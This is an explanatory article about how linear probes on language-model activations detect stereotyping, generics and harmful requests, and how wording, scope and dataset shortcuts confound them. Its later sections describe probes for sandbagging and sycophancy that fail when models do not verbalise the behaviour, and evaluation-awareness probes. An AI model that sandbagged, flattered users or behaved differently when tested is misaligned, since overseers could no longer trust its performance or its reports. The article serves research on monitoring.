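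The evidence is fairly consistent that generics encourage people to treat a group as a meaningful category and to expect its members to be alike. Whether people also infer an inborn cause is disputed and depends partly on the trait. Rhodes and colleagues accept that adults are more sensitive than children to the content of a generic, so the argument for flagging harmless generics is weaker for a probe that monitors text written for adults.

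### Are stereotypes generic beliefs?

*Investigating the cognitive structure of stereotypes* (Hammond and Cimpian, 2017) distinguishes generic beliefs about a group, such as the belief that men are strong, from statistical beliefs, such as an estimate of how common strength is among men. The study found that people's generic beliefs predicted their social judgements better than their statistical beliefs did. In his slides on this research, *Generics and Stereotypes*, Cimpian reports that the result did not depend on how much participants wanted to appear virtuous. He suggests that people rely on generic beliefs because they are easier to reason with.

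This supports the idea that stereotypes are generalisations, but it concerns the form of beliefs rather than sentences. Someone who holds the generic belief that Craguils are thieves may express it by telling a story about one Craguil, so a content probe could be right to flag the story.

Not everyone accepts that most stereotypes are generic. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, replies to two psychologists, Bian and Cimpian, who had criticised research on the accuracy of stereotypes. It objects that they declared, without empirical evidence, that most stereotypes are generic beliefs. Some work on language models starts from the same idea. *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, for example, assumes that all the stereotypes it considers are generics. A probe trained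 on examples chosen that way could not show whether generic form matters to stereotyping, because the choice of examples would already assume that it does.

### Generalising over people and over situations

"Craguils are thieves" generalises in two ways. It covers many people, and it describes what they are like in general rather than something they did once. Beukeboom and Burgers separate the two in their social category and stereotype communication framework, which Beukeboom develops further. It divides language about groups into labels, which identify the people a statement is about, and descriptions of those people's behaviour or characteristics. Both have content and form.

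| | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The category and its connotations, such as "immigrants" or "parasites" | How many people it covers, and whether it is a noun or a longer phrase |
| Description | The behaviour or trait, and whether it is good or bad | How abstract it is, from "A hits B" through "A hurts B" and "A hates B" to "A is aggressive" |

According to the framework, these choices reflect how far a speaker sees a group as a single coherent unit (its entitativity), which traits the speaker associates with the group, and how fixed those traits seem. The choices also pass these perceptions on to the listener. Stereotypes are strongest when people see a coherent group with fixed traits.

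Crossing the two kinds of generalisation gives four versions of the accusation against Craguils.

| | One occasion | In general |
|---|---|---|
| One Craguil | That Craguil stole a bag. | That Craguil is a thief. |
| The whole group | Every Craguil stole a bag that day. | Craguils are thieves. |

"Craguils are thieves" describes a group and a lasting trait, while "That Craguil stole a bag" describes one person and a single act. If a probe scores the generic higher, it may be responding to either difference. Anyone who adopts the generalisation or conjunction definition therefore has to decide whether "That Craguil is a thief" should count as stereotyping. The definition Damo and colleagues use excludes it because it attributes the trait to only one person.

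Word classes are a poor guide to which kind of generalisation a sentence makes. Beukeboom gives the example of "run", which describes an observable action in "He runs to his work" but a trait in "He is a person who runs from responsibility". "The girl helped her mother yesterday" reports one event, but changing "yesterday" to "always" makes it a claim about her habits. An annotator therefore has to record the kind of generalisation a sentence makes in context, and labels from a grammar tool need checking by hand.

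People also choose between these forms systematically. Research on the linguistic expectancy bias has found that people tend to describe behaviour that fits a stereotype in abstract terms ("the woman is emotional") and behaviour that contradicts it in concrete terms ("the man is crying"). Stereotyped content and general form will therefore tend to occur together in freely written text. Collecting real examples instead of inventing them will not remove a form confound and may well introduce one.

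### Nouns, adjectives and "people who are"

The form of a label can matter even when it covers the same people. Beukeboom concludes that plural nouns make a group seem more of a unit than labels with adjectives or longer descriptions do. Two of the studies he cites tested how nouns affect judgements about individuals. Gelman and Heyman (1999) told children about a girl who ate a lot of carrots, and either called her "a carrot-eater" or said that she "eats carrots whenever she can". Children who heard the noun thought the habit more lasting. Carnaghi and colleagues (2008) compared nouns with adjectives in descriptions of adults, such as "an athlete" and "athletic". Nouns led participants to expect more behaviour that fitted the description and made them less ready to classify the person in other ways.

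In "Craguils are thieves", the noun "Craguils" labels the group and the noun "thieves" turns stealing into an identity. Changing the sentence to "Craguils steal" keeps the generalisation but removes the second noun, so a probe's score could fall for that reason alone. "That Craguil is a thief" is a better match for the original than "That Craguil steals", because it keeps the noun "thief".

Style guides often recommend phrases such as "people who are Craguils" in place of a bare noun. Rhodes and colleagues expect that a heavily modified phrase, such as "hazel-eyed Brooklyn boys", would not lead listeners to essentialise the group. That is a prediction about elaborate descriptions of groups that nobody normally names, and "people who are Craguils" still names a familiar sort of category. "People who are Craguils are thieves" also remains a generic. It makes the same accusation about the same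 people, so under all three definitions a correct probe should still flag it. (The change does affect the probabilities that language models assign to quantifiers, which is a separate matter.)

### Stereotypes without generics, and generics without stereotypes

A speaker can convey a stereotype without using a generic. In one of the posts used in *Towards Countering Essentialism*, the writer claims to speak English but not the language of liberals, and uses an insult to name that language. Readers understand that the writer thinks liberals are stupid, but the sentence contains no generic and doesn't mention stupidity. Beukeboom contrasts the statement that the Japanese are industrious with a report that a Mr Sato routinely stayed late in the office. The report is about one man, but in the right conversation it can serve as evidence for the generalisation.

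Such cases are common enough to matter. Of the English messages in which Damo and colleagues found a stereotype, 95 only implied it and 380 stated it. They also labelled the scope of each stereotype:

| Scope | What it covers | English messages |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Generic or statistical claims | 339 |
| Essentialist | Traits presented as inherent, biological or fixed | 89 |
| Universal | Claims without exceptions, for example with "all" | 47 |

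The largest category combines generics with claims about "most" members of a group, so the labels can't show how many messages were generics, or whether a probe treats "Craguils are thieves" differently from "Most Craguils are thieves". The dataset is also a poor source of negative examples, since 476 of its 496 English messages contain a stereotype and the other 20 are still hate speech.

Annotators agreed much more about scope than about whether a stereotype was present. The English annotators' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.92 for scope and 0.54 for the presence of a stereotype, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They judged scope only in messages already identified as stereotypes, so the two tasks were not equally hard. Still, the difference helps explain the appeal of the generalisation definition, since general claims may be easier to label consistently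 than stereotypes.

But that definition also covers many harmless and useful statements. "Muslims celebrate Ramadan" and "Italians eat pasta" are generics about groups, and so are "Women are underpaid" and "Black people face discrimination", which are true and draw attention to injustice. A platform that filtered posts with a generalisation probe would remove complaints about discrimination along with expressions of prejudice. Even Beukeboom, who considers generalisation central to how people communicate stereotypes, says that generalising is not necessarily harmful and helps people make sense of a complicated social world. He thinks the harm comes when people forget how much a generalisation leaves out and judge individuals by it.

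Rhodes and colleagues report one finding that counts against even protective generics. American parents who used more generics about race had children with more racial bias, although most of what these parents said was about structural racism. The finding is a correlation, and parents might talk more about racism because their children have already said something prejudiced. It may be a reason to choose words carefully with young children, but it gives little reason to call "Black people face discrimination" a stereotype.

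### Countering stereotypes by changing their scope

If generalisation is part of the harm, changing a stereotype's scope should reduce the harm even when the trait stays the same. *Towards Countering Essentialism* compares five kinds of reply to a stereotype such as "Scots are drunkards". Two broaden the stereotype, one to another group ("Americans can also be drunkards") and one to people in general ("Lots of people are drunkards"). Two give exceptions, one listing individual Scots who are not drunkards and one listing types of Scot who are not. The fifth says only that all groups deserve tolerance.

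Crowdworkers acting as content moderators chose among machine-written replies to 227 stereotypes. The reply about "lots of people" was the most popular, and lists of exceptions were the least. Many of the exceptions were false (one list of Ethiopians included Michael Jackson), but the lists were no more popular relative to the other replies when the analysis left out replies that participants had marked as incorrect. The study measured which replies people preferred but did not test whether any of them changed someone's mind.

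*Speaking of Kinds* (2022) measured the beliefs of 497 children aged 4 to 7. Correcting a generic by narrowing it to one individual made children less inclined to think that group membership explained what someone was like. Broadening a generic about gender to a wider category reduced their support for gender norms. Neither correction changed their beliefs about whether features were inherited. Changing the scope thus affected only some of the inferences that make stereotypes harmful, which suggests that form is one part of the harm.

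Damo and colleagues applied the idea to language models that write replies to hate speech. The replies were rated higher on qualities such as specificity and factuality when the prompts included information about the stereotype. That information covered the type of trait, whether the stereotype was implied, and its scope, so the improvement does not show that scope in particular helped.

These replies also make useful test sentences. "Lots of people are thieves" keeps the trait and the general form but drops the group. A stereotype probe should not flag it under any of the three definitions.

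### Turning a definition into tests

Before collecting examples, the builder of a probe should write down a definition of stereotyping, including which groups and traits count and whether implied generalisations and claims with "most" do. The definition then determines what should happen to the score when a sentence changes.

| Change | Content | Generalisation | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Craguils are thieves" to "That Craguil is a thief" | same | falls | falls |
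| "Craguils are thieves" to "Craguils live in valleys" | falls | same | falls |
| "Craguils live in valleys" to "That Craguil lives in a valley" | same | falls | neither flagged |
| "That Craguil stole a bag" to "That Craguil bought a bag" | falls | same | neither flagged |
| "Craguils are thieves" to "People who are Craguils are thieves" | same | same | same |
| "Craguils are thieves" to "Lots of people are thieves" | falls | falls | falls |

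"Same" allows for small random differences. The entries that say "neither flagged" are looser because a linear probe can't respond to scope only when the content is harmful. If content and form each add a fixed amount to the score, as in the worked example with the vectors c and g, making a sentence specific lowers the score by the same amount whether it is about theft or valleys. The probe can still satisfy the conjunction definition if its threshold is higher than the score for either content or form alone. In the worked example, the highest score that should not be flagged was 4 and "Craguils are thieves" scored 5, so the threshold would have to fall between them.

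The right definition depends on what the probe is for. The content definition suits a test of whether a model's stories keep casting members of one group as thieves, because each story is about individuals. A publisher of books for young children might want the generalisation definition, given the experiments on Zarpies. The conjunction definition is a sensible default for a monitor that looks for prejudiced claims. The monitor would not flag travel guides or crime reports, but it would miss prejudice expressed through anecdotes unless the definition counts implied generalisations.

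Readers can use the same table to judge someone else's probe. If its positive examples are all like "Craguils are thieves" and its negative ones are all like "That Craguil bought a bag", the examples fit all three definitions equally well, so calling it a stereotype probe doesn't specify which kind of stereotyping it detects.

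## How language models represent generic and quantified statements

A linear probe can only use information that the model's activations contain. If a model had the same activations for "Craguils are thieves" and "That Craguil is a thief", no probe could tell them apart, and genericity could not confound a stereotype probe. The activations do differ, and the difference could come from the words, the grammatical construction or the scope of the claim.

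A probe that averages over the whole sentence can easily detect a word such as "that", because it has direct access to it. The evidence that probes can detect constructions is less direct. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) computed the difference between the mean representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences at the final punctuation mark, using examples from linguistics papers and a textbook. They then tested this direction on 67 other datasets, each covering a different grammatical contrast. It beat directions fitted to shuffled labels on 94 per cent of the datasets in the most successful of their 25 models, but on only 13 per cent in the smallest. The last token can therefore carry fairly abstract information about a sentence's structure. But grammaticality is a different property from genericity, and both Craguil sentences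 are grammatical.

The same study shows that it is hard to isolate one property with a probe. Probes trained on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones were at most 3.2 percentage points less accurate than usual, so they were not just detecting probable text. Yet about 11 per cent of the grammaticality probes also worked on datasets about other properties, such as plausibility and truth. Accuracy was higher when the training and test sentences shared more vocabulary.

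### Is this bear daxable?

*Bears, all bears, and some bears* studies scope more directly by copying a 2002 experiment by Gelman and colleagues. They told four-year-olds and adults that all bears, bears or some bears had an unfamiliar property, then showed them a picture of a bear and asked whether it had the property too. Participants extended the property most often after "all", less often after the generic and least often after "some".

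Because the original experiment used pictures, the researchers chose vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They began with ten models and gave them two pretests based on the originals. One tested whether the models could recognise what was in a picture, using five pictures of each of 1,222 categories and four questions about each picture, three of them about things it didn't show. Even the best model answered all 20 questions correctly for only 66 per cent of categories, so the main experiment used only categories that the selected models had got entirely right.

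The other pretest was about "all" and "some". For example, models were told that 20 of the 20 blocks on a table were red, then asked whether all of them were. Many models tended to answer no. Only two, the versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on every type of question. Dropping the other eight was reasonable, because a model that gets "all" wrong can't be used to compare generics with it. But the findings therefore come from two sizes of a single model.

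In the main experiment, a prompt might state that bears are daxable and ask whether "my bear" is daxable. The researchers divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Across 12,000 text prompts and 60,000 prompts with pictures, both models followed the same order as people, with "yes" most probable after "all" statements, less probable after generics, and least probable after "some" statements. "Yes" was also less probable after generics about objects than after generics about animals, so the strength of the inference depended on the subject as well as the grammatical form. The experiment included no groups of people.

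### Do activations follow the wording or the scope?

These answers don't show that models represent scope, because the three premises begin with different words and a model could be reacting to those. The researchers therefore added a second wording for each kind of claim.

| Scope | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| All | All bears are daxable. | Every bear is daxable. |
| Generic | Bears are daxable. | A bear is daxable. |
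| Some | Some bears are daxable. | Certain bears are daxable. |

They gave the larger model 250 sentences of each of the six types, all about animals with invented properties, with no question attached. They recorded the activation at the last token in every layer. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the sentences along the first two directions.

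In the early layers the sentences were mixed together. From layer 13 of 36 they began to separate by scope, and at layer 18 they formed three clear groups: "every bear" with "all bears", "certain bears" with "some bears", and "a bear" with "bears". If the activations reflected only wording, the plot should have shown six clusters. The groups moved closer together in later layers, but sentences with the same scope remained nearest to each other.

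Grammar alone doesn't explain the groups. "Every bear is daxable" has a singular noun and verb, like "A bear is daxable", yet it was grouped with the plural "All bears are daxable". The influence of individual words is harder to rule out. "All" and "every" are near-synonyms, so a model that only carried the first word forward might group them together. But this less easily explains why the two generics were grouped together, since one starts with "a" and the other has no article. Their grouping is therefore the best evidence in the study that the model represents scope.

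Sentences that overlap in the two-dimensional plot may be far apart in the thousands of other dimensions, so a linear probe might still separate "every bear" from "all bears" perfectly. The researchers also measured the distances between the groups, but in the same two dimensions, so this wasn't an independent check. They acknowledge that such analyses may favour certain kinds of feature, and that they did not alter the activations to see whether the model's answers changed.

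The sentences in this dataset differed only in scope, the animal and the invented property. Real posts about social groups also differ in topic, tone and length, so scope might account for much less of the variation there. The dataset also had no sentences about one individual, such as "This bear is daxable", so the contrast between a kind and an individual, which matters most for the Craguil probe, remains untested.

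### Which quantifier fits a generic best?

Another way to study scope is the test that Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues used to find which quantifier makes the rest of a sentence easiest to predict. For a sentence s and a quantifier q, they calculated

H(q + s) = −(1/|P|) Σ log p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)

The sum runs over P, the set of tokens after the verb, which express the property. H is the average surprisal of these tokens, which is low when the model assigns them high probability. The quantifier with the lowest H is the "p-acceptable" one.

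In "Tigers have stripes", the property is the single word "stripes". As an invented example, suppose a model gives this word a probability of 0.5 after "All tigers have", 0.4 after "Most tigers have" and 0.1 after "Some tigers have". The surprisals are 0.69, 0.92 and 2.30, so "all" has the lowest and is the p-acceptable quantifier. The measure includes only that quantifier, not how close "most" was.

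Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi (2024), in *Quantifying Generalizations*, found that models were not strongly sensitive to quantification, although they seemed to encode a meaning linked to generic structure. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues tested their measure on ConGen, their collection of 2,873 generic and quantified sentences from web pages and Reddit. With the bare plural as a fourth option, they selected it for under 1 per cent of real generics when they summed surprisal over the whole sentence. Summing over only the property raised this to 34 per cent, slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

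In the largest model tested, accuracy on generics rose by about 20 per cent as the preceding context grew from zero to 20 tokens, while accuracy on quantified sentences rose much less. Context from unrelated documents had no such effect. This suggests that models use earlier sentences to recognise a generic, so a probe trained on isolated sentences may work differently on running text.

In the test on 504 stereotype sentences, "all" was usually the best fit for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones, but for real groups the result depended on how the sentence named the group. When sentences used phrases like "people who are liberal" instead of "liberals", "some" became the most common best fit for negative stereotypes. For invented groups such as craguils, "all" remained the most common even with "people who are". With a version of the model trained to follow instructions, "some"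 was the best fit more often for real groups, but "all" was still often the best fit for negative claims about invented ones.

A preference for "all" is not limited to stereotypes, so there is reason to be careful when the researchers treat it as a sign of prejudice. The same caution applies to their suggestion that instruction training may not reduce bias towards unfamiliar groups. When Abassy and colleagues applied the measure to generics on a wide range of topics, "all" was the most common best fit in each of six models, at 30 to 42 per cent of the ConGen items.

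The difference between negative and positive stereotypes may also have a grammatical cause. Six of the twelve negative predicates for invented groups use a noun for a type of person, such as "are murderers" or "are terrorists". Only one of the twelve positive predicates does ("are great musicians"), and most of the others are like "work really hard". The negative and positive sentences therefore differ in form as well as content, and nouns can make a trait seem more lasting. For real groups, the positive sentences are about food and traditions, such as Spaniards loving gazpacho in summer, which are not the opposites of the corruption and cheating in the negative sentences.

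Even when "all" fits best, the model may not treat "Craguils are thieves" as "All Craguils are thieves". In *Generics are not quantificational*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues (2026) compared thousands of naturally occurring generics with quantified sentences. They found that model probabilities reproduce many known facts about quantifiers, as well as differences between generics and their quantified counterparts. They conclude that generics do not contain a hidden quantifier, contrary to the standard view in linguistics. In Abassy and colleagues' summary, no single quantifier preserves a generic's meaning. If so, the p-acceptable quantifier is only the nearest of several imperfect paraphrases.

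Those who think generics contain a hidden quantifier can reply that expressions with the same meaning may occur in different kinds of text, so different probabilities need not imply different meanings. They can also say that generics resemble adverbs such as "usually" more than words such as "all", a possibility that the ConGen paper leaves for future work. Someone building a probe doesn't have to settle this. If generics and quantified sentences follow different patterns in text, a probe may be able to separate them by those patterns, whatever generics mean.

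### Do models treat generics as universal claims?

In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) found evidence that language models overgeneralise from generics, sometimes treating a generic as if it had no exceptions, as people do when they accept "All ducks lay eggs". The models also had some difficulty reasoning about exceptions.

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested 28 models with premises such as "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". When asked whether it was reasonable to infer that Chuck is cute, the models correctly answered yes 80 per cent of the time on average. When asked whether this followed deductively, they correctly answered no only 25 per cent of the time. The right answer was no because a generic allows exceptions. The models answered that the conclusion followed deductively about 75 per cent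 of the time, whether the premise was "Cats are cute" or "All cats are cute".

Such models may have treated the generic as a universal claim, but they may also have failed to distinguish deduction from reasonable inference, or simply tended to answer yes. All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better. The main tests left out social groups, partly because safety training against stereotyping might have affected the answers.

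This is consistent with the experiment with bears, which measured probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 after a statement with "all" and 0.8 after a generic, it will answer yes both times, although its internal states differ. A model's written answers therefore don't reliably show whether a probe could tell generics from universal claims.

### What makes models accept a generic

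A probe trained on generics could also respond to how true or acceptable they seem. Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models to rate generics using the scales from the study by Ryu and colleagues. Six had 7 to 9 billion parameters, four were larger, and two were reasoning models. Like people, the models were more likely to accept generics with high prevalence or high cue validity. But for generics that ascribe a feature to a kind, those two factors explained only 3 to 42 per cent of the variance in each model's ratings, compared with 55 per cent for people.

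The researchers added four more factors. Two came from psychology: whether the property is characteristic of the kind, and whether it is striking. To find the other two, they asked the smaller models to explain their ratings. Explanations that accepted a statement used words such as "correct" and "known", while those that rejected one used "incorrect" and "implies all". So the researchers had the models rate each statement's factual accuracy and its overreach, meaning how far it claims more than is warranted.

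Factual accuracy was the strongest predictor in almost every model, and for the ConGen generics it often doubled the variance explained. Prevalence and the other psychological factors mattered largely because they correlated with accuracy. Models still rejected as unacceptable up to a quarter of the statements they rated accurate. "Humans are over three years old", for example, is true of nearly everyone but makes a poor generic.

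Strikingness made little difference to whether the models accepted a generic. All twelve rated generics such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria" as more striking than the others, but treated them like any other generics about rare properties. Leslie's theory, by contrast, holds that people accept striking generics on less evidence. A probe could still pick up strikingness. If its positive examples are all accusations of violent crime, it might learn to detect danger rather than stereotypes.

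### Changing the ratings from inside

A factor can predict a model's ratings without the model using it. To test whether models use the factors, Abassy and colleagues steered the six smaller models. They recorded activations while a model read a question about each factor, such as how factually accurate a ConGen generic was. At each layer, they fitted a regression of the activations on the model's ratings of all six factors at once. This gave a direction for each factor with the others held constant, which a difference of means doesn't do.

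They then asked each model to rate the acceptability of 200 generics from −3 to +3, while adding or subtracting one direction at a time from the activations at one layer, at the last token of the question. They scaled each direction to 0.5 or 1 times the typical distance of the activations from their mean. They measured the expected rating, which is the average of the possible answers weighted by their probabilities.

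Shifting an activation by a fixed amount may move it further than real sentences ever differ, so the researchers also swapped positions between sentences. They took each generic in the lowest quarter for a factor and replaced its position along that factor's direction with that of a random generic from the highest quarter, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They also did the reverse and subtracted one change from the other. The table gives the range across the six models.

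| Direction | Change in rating per unit of push | Change in rating from swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.59 to 2.50 | 0.05 to 1.79 |
| Prevalence | 0.47 to 1.82 | 0.11 to 0.72 |
| Cue validity | 0.30 to 1.81 | 0.04 to 0.58 |
| Characteristic property | 0.18 to 1.52 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| Strikingness | 0.22 to 0.51 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Overreach | −0.88 to −0.11 | −0.58 to 0.00 |
| Random | −0.09 to 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

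Pushing the activations in a random direction has little effect. The overreach direction provides a second control, because adding it lowered the acceptability rating in all six models. It would have raised the rating if the factor directions encoded only a tendency to answer with a higher number. They might have done so, since five of the six factor questions, including overreach, used the same −3 to +3 scale as acceptability.

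Pushing along the strikingness direction raised ratings by up to half a point, but swapping positions changed them by at most 0.07. The swaps were needed because a large push can produce an effect that the normal differences between sentences do not.

The comparison between factors is less reliable than the comparison with the random direction. The researchers report all the effects at the layer where factual accuracy had its largest effect, which may make it look stronger relative to the other factors. The directions also come from prompts containing a question about each factor. Ordinary text contains no such question, so the same information might be harder to detect there with a probe.

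### Truth and plausibility as confounds for a stereotype probe

Abassy and colleagues' ratings include a few generics about social groups, although the study did not steer these specifically. Like people, the models judged that most engineers are male, but they rated "Engineers are male" as inaccurate and overreaching. On average, all twelve models rejected generalisations about people more than prevalence and cue validity would predict. Models may learn to treat common stereotypes as false claims about a group.

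If language models represent whether a generic is accurate, a probe could separate stereotypes from harmless generics such as "Muslims celebrate Ramadan" by detecting which sentences the model represents as inaccurate. Matching the grammar of the stereotypes and the harmless sentences would not remove this confound, because both are generics. Such a probe might also flag the false generic "Tigers are vegetarians" as a stereotype, and would probably miss a stereotype that the model represented as accurate.

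"That Craguil is a thief" is also more plausible than "Craguils are thieves", for the same reason that a claim about "some" Craguils is. The pair "Craguils have lungs" and "That Craguil has lungs" avoids this difference because both sentences are almost certainly true. If a probe's score falls by a similar amount from the generic to the specific sentence in both pairs, this suggests that scope or wording causes the drop, rather than plausibility.

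None of these studies trained a probe for stereotyping or any other harm. They make it likely that scope, truth and plausibility are all available in a model's activations, but a stereotype probe's training examples will determine which of them it uses.

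## How probes for harmful requests and other targets came to read wording

Researchers have found that some probes for other targets rely on wording, and harmful requests are the best-studied case. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, using the activation at the last token of each request. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate for every model on unseen requests from the same two collections. The researchers then tested what the probes had learned.

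A Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, sorted the same kinds of request with 84 to 100 per cent accuracy, usually above 95. The probes could therefore have scored almost as well by relying on vocabulary, though this doesn't prove that they did. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94 to 98 per cent.

For a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They also had GPT-4o reword the harmless versions, and they collected ordinary questions that contain alarming words.

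| Harmless requests | Share the probes flagged as harmful |
|---|---|
| Rewrites with the grammar of a harmful request ("How to make a bread") | 63 to 92% |
| The same kind of rewrite after rewording | 0 to 17% |
| Questions with alarming words ("How to kill a Python process") | 40 to 80% |

(One caption in the paper has the first result the wrong way round and describes accuracy on the rewrites as high. The figures show that it fell to between 8 and 37 per cent.)

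The probes had apparently learned both a way of phrasing requests and a set of trigger words. But rewording changed more than the phrasing. It probably also fixed some strange sentences, since "Make a bread" is odd English and an example in GPT-4o's instructions changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes".

The study also gives no results for reworded harmful requests. A probe that classifies anything unlike its training examples as harmless would do well on reworded harmless text, and these probes tended to do this. They detected only 0 to 43 per cent of the harmful requests that Wang and colleagues took from two new collections, but classified 79 to 95 per cent of the harmless requests from another new collection as harmless.

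### Is the method at fault, or the training data?

The harmful and harmless collections differed in form as well as harmfulness, a confound also present in the Craguil probe's training sentences. The obvious objection is that the result shows a flaw in the data but doesn't show that the models lack a representation of harm.

One of the study's results supports the objection. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, they answered correctly at least 96 per cent of the time on every dataset. The researchers attribute the probes' failure to probing itself, partly because logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the harmless rewrites. But all these classifiers were trained on the same data, so comparing them can't show whether the method or the training examples caused the failure.

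Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used much more varied data, with 105,000 prompts from 18 collections of attacks and ordinary requests. A probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections, but 0.912 when Fomin tested it on a collection left out of training. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points.

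Many of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could get the right answer by recognising the source. Fomin looked for such shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret. For each feature j, Fomin compared its weight in the full classifier, w, with its weight after leaving out collection i:

r = the smallest value of w(without i) / w, over all collections i

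A feature with r near 1 matters about equally whichever collection is missing, while the usefulness of a feature with r near 0 or negative depends on one particular collection. Between 28 and 44 per cent of the most important features were shortcuts of the second kind.

This partly supports the objection. More varied data produced a far better probe than Wang and colleagues' single pairs of collections did, but some of the remaining weakness has another cause. Standard corrections, such as reweighting the examples or removing the directions that identify collections, did not close the gap, and it persisted for collections that contained both harmful and harmless prompts.

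### How much better prompts and tests help

A probe may also work better if the model is prompted to judge the request before the probe reads its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed each request with a short instruction telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They read the activation at the end of this instruction and tested the probes only on collections left out of training.

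On a Llama model, the instruction raised the average AUROC from 0.898 to 0.936. An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining what the letters meant, raised it to 0.934. Adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean made hardly any difference. Gains were similar on a Gemma model and small on a Qwen model whose probe was already good.

The A and B labels worked, so the gain doesn't depend on words like "malicious" in the instruction. But the requests still contained their own trigger words, which the probe could use. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness, because the added instruction is the kind of pattern that Wang and colleagues warned about.

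These results look much better than Wang and colleagues' figures for new collections, but part of the difference comes from the measure. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, and a probe can do this fairly well but still miss most of the harmful ones in use. Both studies used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Without the added instruction, David and Fomin's Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench, but it caught only 24 per cent of the harmful requests when the threshold was set to flag just 1 per cent of harmless ones. The malicious-or-benign instruction raised these figures to 0.91 and 45 per cent.

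Testing a probe on a new dataset also misses any shortcut that still works there. If every stereotype dataset contrasted generics with other kinds of sentence, a probe that detected generics would transfer well between them.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Safety Probes* that some of their own prompts presented requests as numbered test items, and that the numbers correlated with the labels, so a probe could use them as a shortcut. An earlier check with paraphrased requests had lowered the AUROC by only 0.7 points. This seemed reassuring, but the paraphrases left the numbers in place, so the check could not show whether the probe relied on them.

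They then gave every item the same number, made sure that no request appeared in both the training and test sets, and trained new probes. They tested whether these probes transferred to 800 requests from an outside source, half of them unsafe. The safe and unsafe requests came from the same source, so recognising the source couldn't help a probe tell them apart. Probes on four models scored between 0.873 and 0.886, while a classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the same original data, scored 0.607.

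This is good evidence that activations contain information about harmful requests beyond vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the probe doesn't rely on grammar, since a classifier based on word frequencies ignores most of a sentence's structure. If unsafe requests in both sources tend to have a certain construction, a probe could transfer by detecting that construction.

Further probes predicted whether a model would give an answer that other models judged unsafe. Their AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 even among harmful requests alone, so they did more than separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The study doesn't establish which features of the requests the probes used.

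Length can be a confound too. In one of Li, Yang and colleagues' older tests, which varied the persona in a conversation, response length alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama, while the probe reached 0.728. The same problem could arise in a stereotype dataset, since "Craguils are thieves" has three words and "That Craguil bought a bag" has five.

### Probes that need the model to say what it is doing

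Safety researchers also build probes to detect how a model is behaving, and these can depend on text that reveals the behaviour. For example, a system prompt may instruct the model to do badly on a test, or the model's written reasoning may include a plan to do so.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, examined probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Filtering out text that revealed these behaviors lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

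The study also used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular fault in order to study it. These models showed the behaviour without putting it into words.

| Behaviour | AUROC with revealing text present | AUROC on model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The sandbagging probe thus performed close to chance. The extra training that creates a model organism also changes its activations, which might lower a probe's score for reasons unrelated to text. This objection applies less to the filtering results. Probes may not always fail, however, since *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that they can detect deception that a model doesn't verbalise.

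Whether a stereotype probe should rely on wording depends largely on whether it is meant to judge sentences or decisions. The wording of "Craguils are thieves" is evidence that the sentence expresses a stereotype, so a probe that judges sentences should use it. But a model might turn down loan applications from Craguils without writing anything about their honesty, and a probe trained on stereotyped sentences could easily miss that.

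### How the surrounding prompt changes a direction

Wording can affect a probe even when the main text stays the same. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build these probes from the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use.

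Noël wrote six prompts of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed them all around identical task text. Each pair gave a direction. Noël compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Directions from the same pair of prompts but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

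Researchers then score each model by how well such a direction separates a standard set of test questions from real user requests. In Noël's main analysis of four Qwen models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in this score. Most of the rest came from the prompts and how each model responded to them.

The choice of prompts could reverse a conclusion. With one pair of prompts, larger models seemed more aware of being tested, and the correlation between score and size (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.94. When Noël kept the prompt announcing the test and changed only the description of ordinary use, the correlation became −0.82.

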